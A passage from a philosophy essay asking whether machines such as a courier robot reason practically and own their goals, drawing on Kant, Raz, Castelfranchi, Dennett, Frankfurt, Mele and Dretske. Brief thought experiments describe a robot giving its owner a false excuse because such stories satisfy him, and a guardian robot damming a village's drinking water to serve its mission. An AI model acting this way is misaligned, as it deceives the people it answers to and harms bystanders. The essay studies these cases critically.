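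Korsgaard's argument therefore counts against the robot being a practical reasoner only if commitment to an end requires a reason for that end. The ukulele example suggests that it doesn't. A more modest view is that a practical reasoner must be able to hold on to an end through passing changes, and the monitoring program is at least a start toward that. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a working paper that defends Kant against Korsgaard's reading, also treats reasoning about means as able to stand on its own. It distinguishes the theoretical question of what would achieve an end from the practical question of whether to take those means. The courier robot seems to answer both, since it chooses a road and then drives down it.

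### Self-legislation and moral feeling

Kant recognized a kind of reasoning that doesn't examine its ends. Its instructions, which he called "imperatives of skill", tell someone how to achieve an end, whether or not the end is good. In Kant's example, quoted in *Digital Technology* (Nagl, 2022), a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's instructions for killing him have equal worth, since each serves its purpose perfectly. Nagl argues that algorithms carry out imperatives of skill mechanically, and that these imperatives are only a small part of practical reason in Kant's sense.

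Manna and Nath (2021) argue in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that a programmer's commands are hypothetical imperatives, which apply only given some further aim. They take that aim to be the happiness of the machine's users. Something external therefore determines the machine's "will", which makes it heteronomous rather than autonomous.

Heteronomy is a poor way to separate machines from people. For Kant, someone who acts only for their own happiness is heteronomous too, even if nobody else told them what to do. Much ordinary human reasoning about lunch, holidays or careers would count as heteronomous, but it is still practical reasoning. The more important difference is that people can also ask whether everyone could act on a principle, and act on it because it passes that test. This is what Kant meant by an agent giving itself a law, rather than making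 up whatever rule it likes.

In a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dieter Schönecker argues that no computer can have practical reason. He mentions a quicker Kantian argument, that practical reason is free while the laws of physics determine what computers do, but he prefers to argue from feeling. He grants that a computer might test whether everyone could act on a principle, but he thinks it still wouldn't understand that it *ought* to follow the result.

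He argues that practical reason is the power to know and will the good. Human beings have desires that can pull against the good, so the moral law is a command for them. They work out what the law requires by reasoning, but they recognise its authority through a feeling, which Kant called respect. A feeling needs someone to feel it, and a computer feels nothing. He concludes that a computer can do what duty requires but can't act from duty, and so has no practical reason.

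Schönecker uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary to show that feelings are more than physical or functional states. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. If the story works, a complete physical description leaves out what experience is like. This applies to descriptions of human brains as well as computers, so the story can't show that computers have no feelings.

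One of the two problems Schönecker admits concerns what Kant called a holy will, such as God's, which has no contrary desires and so needs neither commands nor the feeling of respect. If a holy will can have practical reason without this feeling, perhaps a computer that always follows moral rules can too. Schönecker replies that a computer has no will at all, because willing is always directed at something and a computer's states are not. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute this. The reply also makes his argument depend on whether a computer's states can be about anything, which is not a question about feeling.

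The other problem is that minds seem to have evolved from unconscious matter, so a computer might come to have one too. Schönecker thinks this is possible but very unlikely, because a computer is primitive compared with even a single living cell. He sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. He claims in his chapter's title that practical reason "cannot be artificial", but his argument supports only the conclusion that the computers we know probably don't have it.

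Even if Schönecker's argument succeeded, it would cover only moral reasoning, and the courier robot is choosing a road. The argument would apply to that choice only if combined with the last step of Korsgaard's argument, that reasoning about means depends on principles that tell us which ends to adopt. If that is true, and if we can recognise only through feeling that such principles bind us, then a machine without feelings can't be bound to take the means to any end. Someone who rejects Korsgaard's step can accept everything Schönecker writes about morality and still say that the robot reasons practically about roads.

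### Reasons why and reasons for which

Whether the robot reasons also depends on how its reasons are connected to what it does. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons *why* something happens from the reasons *for which* someone acts. If someone misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping is a reason why he missed it, but not a consideration he acted on. If he goes to the doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he is acting on that consideration. There are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does, which lie in its programming and surroundings. Sandis asks whether a robot can also act on considerations that it takes to favour its action.

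The steering fault is a reason why the robot took the back road, but nobody would call it the robot's reason. The roadworks are a better candidate, because the robot registered them, they lowered the motorway's score, and the lower score changed its route. But it is doubtful whether the robot *took* the roadworks to count in favour of the back road, or whether they merely lowered a score.

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) propose that behaviour is an action if it can be explained in two ways. One explanation gives its physical causes, such as brain chemistry or circuitry. The other gives the reasons the agent puts forward for it, and it must be reasonable to attribute those reasons to the agent. Holding one's breath to stop hiccups has both explanations, while a hiccup has only the physical one. Since behaviour with physical causes can still be an action,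 a machine could be an agent even if engineers could predict everything it did.

Hooker (2018), in an earlier version of the paper under the same title, imagines a housework robot that has left the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are beginning to rust and that its mechanic advised it to stay away from water until it had a protective coating. Hooker thinks it is rational to regard the robot as an agent if its owner can routinely have conversations like this with it. He and Kim don't think a robot needs emotions to be an agent, but Schönecker does.

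But the robot's explanation has to be true as well as coherent. The robot might have left the dishes because a fault in its camera kept it from seeing them, and talked about rust because it had learned that such stories satisfy its owner. The rust would then be neither the reason for which it left the dishes nor even a reason why it did. Checking the explanation means looking at what actually influenced the robot. If the mechanic applied the coating and the robot went back to washing up, that would be some evidence that its answer was true.

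Hooker and Kim hold that the output of a robot's neural network (a program with many connections that engineers adjust through training) is a cause of its behaviour and not a reason for it. They give the example of a driver who avoids a bridge where he once had an accident. If he can explain that the bridge makes him nervous and that he dislikes being nervous, he has a reason, even if the bridge is safe. If he can give no reason, his memory of the accident is only a cause. A network would therefore have to supply reasons along with its choices. They call building a truly autonomous machine an extremely daunting challenge, and don't claim that anyone should try.

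Hooker and Kim also argue that a machine of this kind would have to be ethical. On their view, reasons explain an action only if they are coherent, and ethical principles are just conditions of coherence. Someone who lies merely for convenience must suppose that everyone with the same reason would lie, but then nobody would believe the lies and lying would stop being convenient. They infer that the liar's reasons contradict themselves and so can't explain the lie. This is hard to believe, because "He lied because it was convenient" is a good explanation and may be a good reason to blame him. Their claim about the two kinds of explanation doesn't depend on this argument about ethics, and is more plausible without it.

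### What counts as keeping a patient well

So far the machine's goal has been precise, but people's goals are often vague. Some philosophers think this leaves room for reasoning that is neither Hume's search for causes nor the choice of a new end. Elijah Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), argues against the view that all practical reasoning is about means. It also explains why that view is so natural, since it is hard to see what could support a practical conclusion except a goal or desire that a person already has. Vague goals suggest one way the view may be too narrow, because someone can already have a goal and still not know what would count as achieving it.

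Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends and not about the ends themselves, and gave the example of a doctor, who doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Discussing Aristotle in the 1970s, David Wiggins argued that what contributes to an end can include what would *count* as achieving it. Someone who wants an enjoyable holiday may have to work out what an enjoyable holiday would be before looking for ways to get one. Henry Richardson developed the idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). On his account, specifying an end means adding detail about what, when, how or for whom, so that anyone who achieves the specified end also achieves the original one. A good specification fits well with the person's other ends and commitments.

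Suppose a nursing home tells a machine to "keep the patient well". The patient is 82 and has painful arthritis. On a strong dose of her painkiller, her pain is 2 out of 10 and she is alert for 5 hours a day. On a weak dose, her pain is 5 and she is alert for 11 hours. The machine has all this information, so it has nothing more to learn about the drug's effects. It should give the strong dose if being well mainly means being free of pain, but the weak dose if being well mainly means being able to spend the day as she likes.

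The designers could settle the matter by setting an exchange rate between pain and alertness. The strong dose removes 3 points of pain but takes away 6 hours of alertness. If removing a point of pain is worth 1 hour of alertness, the weak dose is better, and if it is worth 3 hours, the strong dose is better. At 2 hours, the doses are equally good. Whoever chooses the rate has specified what "well" means, so the machine is again in the same position as the courier robot.

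Alternatively, engineers could train the machine on the decisions of experienced nurses and have it predict what the nursing home would accept. This is more flexible, but the machine would still be answering a factual question about what certain people think. A Humean can accept that as reasoning about means to the end of doing what the nursing home wants.

The prediction fails if there is nothing definite to predict. Perhaps the nurses disagree, the home has never considered the question, and the patient is too confused to ask. Suppose the machine then takes into account that she used to refuse sedatives and that she plays cards with her sister every afternoon, and concludes that being well, for her, includes being awake for the cards. If it would also change its conclusion if the sister stopped coming and the patient began to find the afternoons miserable, it would be using reasons to work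 out what its end consists in.

Popa's claim that every goal a machine sets itself is a sub-goal doesn't quite fit this case. For her, the card game is part of being well, whereas the trip to the pharmacy is a step towards it. The machine has therefore made the goal more specific, as well as finding a way to reach it.

A Humean could reply that the machine is still looking for means to some more general end, such as satisfying the patient's desires. But that end is vague too, because the machine would have to decide whether to satisfy the desires she has now or the ones she had before she became confused. Any more general end would probably raise the same sort of question.

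Kant used a similar regress to show that people need a power of judgement. A rule for applying a rule would need a further rule to apply it, so at some point a person has to see that a case falls under a rule without consulting another. Schönecker considers but does not defend the argument that computers lack judgement because they have only rules, since what feels like judgement may be a quick, unconscious weighing that itself follows rules. Like an experienced nurse, a trained network also needn't consult a definition of "well".

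Hooker and Kim's distinction between causes and reasons is a bigger obstacle. Some pattern in the nurses' records might cause a network to select the weak dose, without the card game or anything else about this patient being its reason. The network would then have settled what counts as being well without reasoning about it.

Hooker and Kim's example of a nursing-home robot shows what such reasoning might involve. The robot has a rule to tell the staff when a patient refuses her medicine, and one patient objects. They argue that her objection alone doesn't defeat the rule, because a wish for secrecy isn't a plan of action. But without the medicine she becomes disoriented, and the staff confine disoriented patients to the building. If she has a coherent plan to go out anyway, reporting her refusal would interfere with it. Hooker and Kim therefore add the condition that the robot may report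 a refusal only if the patient agreed to such reports when she entered the home. This is very close to what Richardson means by specification, except that Hooker and Kim do the specifying, not the robot. On their account, a truly autonomous machine would have to formulate such rules itself and give coherent reasons for them.

A machine that could do this would already be reasoning about ends in a limited sense. It could conclude that being well includes playing cards, but it couldn't conclude that the patient's being well is unimportant, because that would mean giving up its final goal. Aristotle's doctor doesn't deliberate about whether the patient's being well matters either, at least while acting as a doctor.

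## People who serve other people's goals

Plenty of people work as Aristotle's doctor does, towards a goal that comes with the job. A soldier doesn't choose which hill his unit will attack, and a defence lawyer doesn't choose whether her client pleads guilty. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides the objectives of a case, while the lawyer has more say over the means, such as which witnesses to call. The courier company and its robot divide the work similarly. Step 2 of the argument was that when one party decides by another's standard, the decision is a step in the other's practical reasoning. Since nobody doubts that lawyers reason practically, it makes sense to test this step on people before applying it to machines.

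Suppose the courier company hires a driver to do the robot's round. It tells her that arriving on time is worth 20, she does the same sum as the robot, and she takes the motorway. Her decision is a step in the company's reasoning, as step 2 implies, but it is also a step in her own, because she is working out how to do her job. If one decision can belong to two parties' reasoning, step 2 doesn't show that either the driver or the robot is less than a full agent. To show that about the robot, the argument needs the stronger claim that its decision belongs *only* to the company's reasoning.

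### Aristotle's living tools

In *Politics*, Aristotle made this stronger claim about people he called slaves by nature. He divided tools into lifeless ones, such as a ship pilot's rudder, and living ones, such as the pilot's lookout. He thought a slave was a living tool that a master owns, and that the slave belongs to the master entirely, as a part belongs to a whole. He described the slave as a living but separate part of the master's body. If he were right, a slave's decision would belong to the master's reasoning alone, much as a hand's movement belongs to the person who moves it.

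Aristotle compared slaves with automatic machines. He wrote that if shuttles could weave by themselves and plectrums could play the lyre, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves.

Aristotle's view rests on his claim that natural slaves can follow reason but do not have it, and cannot deliberate at all. His own remarks make this hard to believe. He mentions a man in Syracuse who taught slaves their duties for a fee, and says that such lessons could extend to cookery. A cook who finds that the fish has gone off has to decide what to serve instead. Aristotle also criticises people who would only give slaves orders, because he thinks slaves need admonition even more than children do. Admonishing people usually involves giving them reasons to behave differently, which is pointless if they can't weigh reasons. Aristotle could answer that slaves follow reasons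 once a master supplies them, but the cook may have to decide when no master is there to do so.

He also conceded that some people are slaves only by law, for instance because an army captured them, and that these people can have the souls of free men. So even on his account, being someone's property doesn't show that a person can't deliberate.

In his *Narrative* (1845), Frederick Douglass described his last weeks in Baltimore, where Hugh Auld held him in slavery. He worked steadily and handed his wages to Auld, who was pleased with the money. Douglass did this so that Auld would not suspect he was planning to escape. Each day's work served both Auld's income and Douglass's freedom, and it was still part of Douglass's own plan despite Auld's power over him.

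If owning a person and directing their work doesn't make their decisions merely the owner's, then owning the robot doesn't make its decisions merely the company's. If they are merely the company's, the reason would have to be something the robot can't do. Aristotle's description of natural slaves, though false of human beings, is closer to true of the robot, which can't work out what to aim at. But the robot does compare roads, so "no power of deliberation at all" may be too strong even for it.

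### Obeying an order for a reason

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how someone can hand over part of a decision and still be reasoning. He set out his account of authority most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

Suppose punctuality is worth only 10, so that the back road scores 7 in the driver's sum and the motorway scores 6, but the dispatcher tells her to take the motorway. If his instruction were an ordinary reason worth half a point, the motorway would score 6.5 and she would still take the back road. Raz thought that an instruction from a genuine authority instead replaces some of the reasons she would otherwise have weighed, such as the toll and the traffic. She can still believe that the back road is better, but she shouldn't act on that belief.

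An authority needs a justification for having this effect. According to Raz, the normal one is that people do better at what they already have reason to do by following the authority than by relying on their own judgement. The driver has agreed to deliver parcels, so she already has a reason to do it well. The dispatcher's instructions help her do so because he can see every van and queue on his screen, while she can see only the lorry in front.

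This account fits some employers badly. Raz held that an authority should base its directives on reasons that apply to the people who must obey them, and companies often give orders simply to make a profit. If the dispatcher tells the driver to go out on bald tyres, obeying him won't help her do anything she already had reason to do. She might go anyway because she fears losing her job, but that fear is an ordinary reason, which she would weigh against the danger.

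Step 2 is therefore partly right about orders. When the driver defers to the dispatcher, the dispatcher settles something she would otherwise have settled herself. But she has her own reason for deferring, and she has to judge how far that reason extends. If she finds an injured cyclist on the slip road, the instruction to take the motorway doesn't displace her reason to stop.

Engineers could build something similar into the robot. A command from the dispatcher could make the program skip comparing the roads, and another rule could make the robot stop for injured people. The robot could also keep a record of the dispatcher's mistakes and ignore him if he kept sending it into traffic jams. It would then defer to him only while doing so improved its deliveries, which is quite close to what Raz describes. But its deference would still depend entirely on the value the company gave to punctuality,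 whereas the driver can ask whether she should be working for this company.

### Taking on someone else's goal

The difference between serving another's goal and merely having it also applies to software. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) asked how an artificial agent could deal with others without losing control of its own beliefs and goals. He distinguished executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent carries out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns whether the goal is its own. He argued that an agent keeps control of its goals through "self-interested goal adoption". *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) explains that, under this principle, an agent adopts another's goal only if it believes that doing so will help it reach goals it already has.

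He also pointed out that promises and threats can't change what someone believes. If the company offered the driver a bonus to use the motorway, she might well do so, but the bonus wouldn't convince her that the motorway is quicker.

*Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) defines adoption more exactly. One agent adopts another's goal if it comes to have that goal because it believes the other has it, and keeps it only while it believes this. The driver meets this definition, because she would stop delivering the company's parcels if it closed its delivery business. When the company did close that business and sold the robot, the robot went on using the 20 in a hospital, because it had no belief about who wanted punctuality or whether they still did.

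The robot's goal belongs in a different category on Castelfranchi's list, goals "written from outside", which involve no real choice. He puts orders among the goals an agent adopts, because an agent can disobey an order and needs a motive to follow it.

The 1995 condition is too strict for people, who sometimes help a stranger without expecting anything in return. Castelfranchi's later work allows for this, though he thinks such altruism is rare. Someone who stops to help may care about the stranger for the stranger's own sake, and may have had no earlier goal that helping would serve. She still has a motive of her own, and that requirement seems to be the part of the condition worth keeping.

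An agent can't adopt every goal for the sake of an earlier one, because it could then never have acquired its first. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe (2003), in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, avoid this regress with what they call motivations. Greed, for example, isn't a goal, because it doesn't specify anything to achieve, but it can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. On their view, an autonomous agent generates goals from its motivations, and it can also take on other agents' goals to further its own ends. The driver therefore doesn't give up her autonomy by signing a contract.

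### Partners and instruments

Some philosophers explain a machine's agency by its relationship with the people who direct it. Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that automated cars and military robots are agents but do not act independently of people. He thinks they are best understood as partners in collaborations that people start, supervise and manage.

Nyholm distinguishes several kinds of agency by what an agent can do. The simplest is that of a robot, imagined by Philip Pettit, that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent also follows rules while it pursues its goal, as a footballer does. It may have a supervisor who can stop it or take over. An agent with what Nyholm calls responsible agency can also understand criticism of its behaviour, and either change what it is doing or defend it with principles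 that others could accept.

Nyholm supports his view by quoting a 2012 report by the US military's Defense Science Board, which states that there are no fully autonomous machines, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. The comparison with soldiers is a good reason to doubt that supervision rules out responsible agency. A soldier whose officer orders him to shoot prisoners can refuse and explain why, so he is a responsible agent in Nyholm's sense even though he is supervised.

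Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that current machines are supervised agents but thinks people use them as instruments rather than collaborate with them, as they use some animals. A farmer who ploughs with an ox, for example, doesn't share a plan with it. This resembles Aristotle's idea of a living tool, except that Köhler applies it to things that plausibly can't share a plan, and he still counts them as agents.

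Whichever of them is right, the relationship doesn't show whether the robot has a goal of its own. An ox still wants hay when a farmer uses it as an instrument, and a robot could be a partner in Nyholm's sense without wanting anything.

### The driver and the robot compared

It helps to compare the driver and the robot on five points. The robot here is the original one, without the added rules.

| Point | Driver | Robot | Does the difference survive? |
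|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | The company told her what punctuality is worth | The company typed the value in | No |
| Discretion | Chooses the road, unless an app chooses for her | Chooses the road | No |
| Endorsement | Has a motive for working to the company's standard | Has no motive for or against it | Yes |
| Power to refuse | Can refuse a job for reasons that have nothing to do with deliveries | Can refuse only if its program contains a rule for doing so | Yes, but engineers could narrow it |
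| Answerability | Can defend the route and her decision to work to that standard | Could at most explain the route | In part |

How much discretion people have mostly reflects how much they are trusted. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe note that employers give employees more freedom over a task as they come to trust them with it, and they suggest treating software the same way. Some human couriers must follow an app's directions at every turn. They have less discretion than the robot, but it would be absurd to conclude that the robot is more of an agent than they are.

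Endorsement doesn't require the driver to approve of the company's goal. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, representing a client doesn't amount to endorsing the client's views, and a good lawyer may dislike everything the client stands for. Similarly, the driver may think it ridiculous to value punctuality at 20 but endorse working to that standard for now, perhaps because she needs the wages or has given her word.

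People can have the power to refuse even when refusing is dangerous. Soldiers risk prison if they disobey, and enslaved people risked far worse, but they could still reason about whether to obey. The power depends on whether considerations outside the assigned goal can count against pursuing it. The driver might turn down a parcel because she suspects it contains stolen medicine. The robot would turn it down too if engineers gave it a rule against carrying stolen goods. Its refusal would be better evidence of practical reasoning if it refused for a reason that nobody had programmed into it.

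A machine could also answer for some of its decisions. If a customer asked why the robot had changed its route, it could truthfully report that the roadworks had lowered the motorway's score. If asked why punctuality was worth so much, it could only cite the value of 20 it was given. The driver, asked the same question, could say that she doesn't set the policy but needs the job. She could also decide that the customer had a point and argue with the dispatcher.

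The differences that survive all depend on the driver having concerns besides the goal that the company gave her. That suggests a narrower version of step 2:

*When one party decides by another's standard, and has no motive of its own for doing so, the decision is only a step in the other's practical reasoning.*

This no longer counts against the driver, who is thinking of her wages, or Douglass, who was thinking of his escape. It also doesn't count against a nurse who works to the hospital's standard because she cares about its patients, since her motive can be concern for the goal itself. It might not count against a being that someone designed to want to serve, either.

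The narrower premise makes the argument harder to apply, because anyone using it must now show that the machine has no motive of its own for pursuing its goal. Showing that people set the goal isn't enough, since the company set the driver's goal too. The lack of a motive is easy to show for the courier robot, whose program only estimates and compares, but it may be much harder to show for a machine whose goals came from training.

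### What the driver does the job for

A defender of the original argument can best reply that the driver does the job for further goals of her own. She delivers parcels to earn money, which she needs to pay the rent and bring up her daughter. If she won the lottery, she might resign. By serving the company's goal she also advances her own plan, whereas the robot has no plan of its own to advance. Popa could accept all of this, because people can pursue their own goals by working for somebody else.

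*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a factory robot with "operating conditions", states it must maintain to carry out its mission. If its map is out of date, it sets itself the goal of updating it. One condition is that the other agents in the factory accept its delivery assignments as reliable, and if they stop, it sets itself goals that could win back their acceptance. The robot therefore looks after itself, and even its reputation, in order to make deliveries, whereas the driver makes deliveries in order to look after herself and her daughter.

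But some people live for their work. A violin maker might eat and sleep mainly so that she can keep making violins, and that doesn't make her any less an agent. So the order in which the robot's goals serve one another can't disqualify it. The defender would have to say that the violin maker cares about violins, or that she could come to think they weren't worth the trouble, and that the robot can't care about its deliveries or come to think they aren't worth making.

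The reply also prevents its defender from saying that everything the robot pursues is subordinate. Punctuality is a sub-goal for the driver, who would stop caring about it if her wages stopped. The courier robot has no further goal that punctuality serves, so punctuality is the final goal in its own calculations and a sub-goal only in the company's plan. The defender therefore has to argue that a goal can be final in a machine's calculations without being the machine's own.

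Engineers could also give the robot a bank account, a motivation to keep it in credit, and the freedom to choose its own clients. The robot would then adopt a client's goal when the client paid and drop it when the money stopped, much as the driver does. The defender would object that the engineers had put the motivation there, but the driver didn't choose to need food, and she probably didn't choose to love her daughter either.

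## Goals implanted by design, evolution or upbringing

Evolution and her own childhood probably shaped the driver's love for her daughter, but nobody would conclude that the love belongs to evolution or to her mother. Anyone who denies that machines own their goals therefore needs a reason other than where the goals came from.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, illustrates this problem with an imagined robot. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over 400 years, and distant descendants may not bother to look after it. A fixed site could provide plenty of water and sunlight, but the capsule would be stuck there if somebody decided to build a motorway through it. So the owner builds a giant robot that can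 move away from danger, and goes to sleep inside it.

Since the owner is unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, recognise danger and decide whether to cooperate with robots guarding other sleepers that need the same fuel. Its ultimate goal is to keep the owner alive, and it derives other goals from that one. Some of these may turn into projects lasting a century. Dennett adds that another robot might convince it to give up its mission for a different one.

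Dennett was writing about meaning more than about goals. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and John Searle held that a machine's internal states mean something only because people use the machine for something, whereas human thoughts have meaning in their own right. This is easy to accept for a vending machine. One built to take American quarters will also take certain Panamanian coins of the same size, weight and metal. In the United States, accepting a Panamanian coin is a mistake. If a company in Panama chooses the machine to use there, accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. The guardian robot is far more sophisticated, but on Fodor and Searle's view it still has only the purposes it gets from its owner.

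Dennett replied that human beings have a similar history. He took the idea that bodies are "survival machines" for genes from the biologist Richard Dawkins. Genes can't look for food or run from a predator, any more than the sleeper can, and natural selection has produced bodies that do it for them. If the robot's purposes are borrowed from its owner, then by the same reasoning ours are borrowed from our genes. Dennett accepted this, but he thought our purposes were real all the same and saw no reason to treat the robot differently. He added that people can learn to ignore the purposes that come from their genes and find a highest good of their own, as a couple do when they decide not to have children.

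This argument assumes that people own their goals. Someone who doesn't believe that could reverse the argument and conclude that nobody does. The argument also shows only that a goal from an outside source can be an agent's own, not that the guardian's goal is. Still, it makes the guardian's goal hard to dismiss just by pointing out who supplied it.

### A designer who really exists

Popa draws a contrast between biology and AI that would block the comparison with genes. A biological trait looks designed for a purpose, but natural selection explains it without one. In AI, she writes, the design is "not merely metaphorical". Some of a machine's behaviours may survive because they work better than others, as in evolution, but a human design guides the process. The guardian therefore differs from the driver in having an actual person's plan behind it.

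Dennett agreed that genes have no plans, and wrote that they "could not be more stupid". He asked how real purposes could derive from metaphorical ones, and answered that a chain of borrowed purposes has to end somewhere and may as well end in a process that represents nothing. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his surprise that philosophers had dismissed the comparison, since the biology behind it was uncontested. But Popa can accept all of the biology, because she and Dennett disagree about whether it matters that the robot's designer had something in mind.

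Whether someone designed a goal clearly matters for responsibility, because we can ask an engineer why she chose it. It seems to matter much less for whether the goal is the agent's own. The courier robot's memory fault gave it a value that nobody designed, and that value was no more the robot's own than the old one. So a goal doesn't become an agent's own just because nobody designed it.

A person can also own a goal that someone else deliberately gave them. Suppose a boatyard owner brings up his son to love boats so that the son will take over the business. He takes the boy sailing every weekend and keeps him away from football. The father is deliberately shaping what his son loves, and could explain every step. At forty, the son loves boats and would still love them if the yard closed. It would be strange to deny that this love is his own.

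Popa could answer that the father only influenced a child who already had other desires, whereas engineers supply all of a machine's goals. This is a better objection than the one about metaphor, because it shifts the question from who supplied the goal to what else the agent has to judge it by.

### Wanting to have the goal

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt looked for ownership in people's attitudes to their own desires. He compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving, wants to act on some other desire, and feels defeated when he takes the drug. The other takes it with no view about which of his desires he should act on. Frankfurt called the second man a "wanton", a term he also applied to small children and all non-human animals. A wanton can be very clever about getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

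Suppose that in 2250 the guardian can keep the capsule cold only by damming a stream that a village drinks from. It predicts that the villagers won't attack the dam and starts to dig. Despite its foresight, this robot is a wanton at best. To pass Frankfurt's test, it would have to ask whether the goal of guarding the sleeper *should* move it in a case like this, and have a preference about the answer. Dennett supposes that the guardian could monitor its own internal states and comment on them, but monitoring a goal is different from endorsing it. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, he sets a condition close to Frankfurt's, arguing that moral responsibility requires such things as desires about one's desires. He saw little sign of them in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

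But the owner could install the endorsement along with the goal, and an owner worried about desertion would have good reason to. The guardian would then want to protect the sleeper and also want to have that desire. Frankfurt was prepared to accept such cases, since he held that it doesn't matter how a person came to identify with a desire. Many people find this hard to believe because cult members may endorse their devotion as wholeheartedly as anyone endorses anything. Gary Watson raised a different problem in 1975. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it's not obvious why it should count as the agent's own when the first one didn't.

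### The dean, the goddess and Professor Plum

Alfred Mele thinks it matters how a person acquired their values. One of his 1995 examples appears in *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024). Ann works very hard, while Beth takes life more easily and is thriving in her own way. Their dean disapproves and hypnotises Beth so that she becomes Ann's psychological twin. Beth now endorses hard work exactly as Ann does, so Frankfurt's test gives the same result for both. But Ann seems to be living by her own values, and Beth by the dean's.

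The dean overwrote values that Beth already had, but the guardian had no earlier values to overwrite. Mele's later zygote case, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), is closer to the guardian's. It takes place in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. A goddess named Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out how to assemble a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about, and she assembles it. Ernie brings about the event after careful thought and for reasons he endorses, and nobody has interfered with him since his conception.

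If an identical zygote had come about in the usual way, in the same world, Ernie would have had the same life and the same thoughts, so it is hard to see how he would have been freer. Someone who thinks Diana's plan means that Ernie didn't act freely may therefore have to say that nobody is free in a deterministic world.

Derk Pereboom defends that conclusion with four cases in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In each, Professor Plum kills a woman named White for selfish reasons that he endorses.

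- Neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment by remote technology.
- Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
- His family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist.
- He grew up normally in a deterministic world.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ enough to make Plum responsible in one and not the other, so Plum isn't responsible in the last case either. Michael McKenna has replied that one can go through the cases in the opposite direction. If Plum is responsible after a normal childhood, perhaps he is also responsible after the programming.

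The guardian is most like Ernie, or like Plum in the second case. But Mele and Pereboom designed these cases to test freedom and responsibility, and owning a goal seems to require less than either. Someone who excuses the programmed Plum may still call him selfish. The selfishness is his, even though the neuroscientists wanted him to have it. If that's right, his goals are his own even if he isn't to blame for acting on them, and the same could be true of a robot.

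Mele also gives a more precise condition. As Bales interprets him, an implanted desire is compelled if the agent is practically unable to shed it. Humans arguably start life with a few desires like this, including those for food and warmth, but they also have many others that they can shed or that they developed later.

The guardian does surprisingly well by this standard, because another robot might convince it to abandon its mission. If the other robot points out that the water the guardian uses could keep a whole town alive, and the guardian gives up the sleeper for that reason, then the guardian was able to shed its goal. If the other robot rewrote the guardian's memory instead, the guardian would be in Beth's position. A careful owner would try to prevent both. That would make the guardian more reliable, but under Mele's condition it would also make the goal less the guardian's own.

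### What the robot learns for itself

Fred Dretske thought that the right kind of history had to include learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains his theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird goes into a certain visual state when a red pellet is in front of it. After pecking at some pellets and liking the taste, it comes to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske had three conditions for counting the pecking as an action: the internal state goes along with some feature of the environment, the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, and it learns this partly *because* the state goes along with that feature. A thermostat also has an internal state that goes along with cold and turns on the heating, but it didn't learn to do this.

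When Dennett told him about the guardian, Dretske replied that an artefact could come to have meaning of its own, but could not have it at the moment of its creation. On his view, the new robot has only the functions that its engineers assigned to it. After some years of finding its own way around, some of its states could have functions that don't depend on them. (Butlin notes that Dretske was less generous in 1993, when he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning.)

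Dennett made two objections. The first, which he took from Fodor, was that nothing marks the point where learning what a state means ends and using it begins, so any line between them seems arbitrary. The second was that natural selection also works by trial and error, so if learning can give an individual's states a meaning of their own, selection should be able to do the same for the innate states of a species. Dretske replied by denying that there are any innate beliefs. That reply is a problem for anyone who wants to use his theory to test whether a goal is a person's own, because a mother's love for her child is probably partly innate, and few goals seem more clearly a person's own.

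Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are also too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, after it labels a picture, a procedure adjusts its connections to bring its answer closer to the correct label. Eventually some internal pattern triggers the answer "panda" because that pattern tends to occur when the picture shows a panda. AlexNet has learned to respond to pandas much as the bird learned to respond to pellets, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

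Butlin thinks that what AlexNet lacks is instrumental behaviour, meaning behaviour that a system produces because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's answer has no effect on which picture it sees next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, each action affects the next situation. The system also receives a number as a reward, which tells it how well it has just done but not what it should have done. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it moves this estimate in the direction of an error:

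$$\text{error}=R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the action that looks best there, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards.

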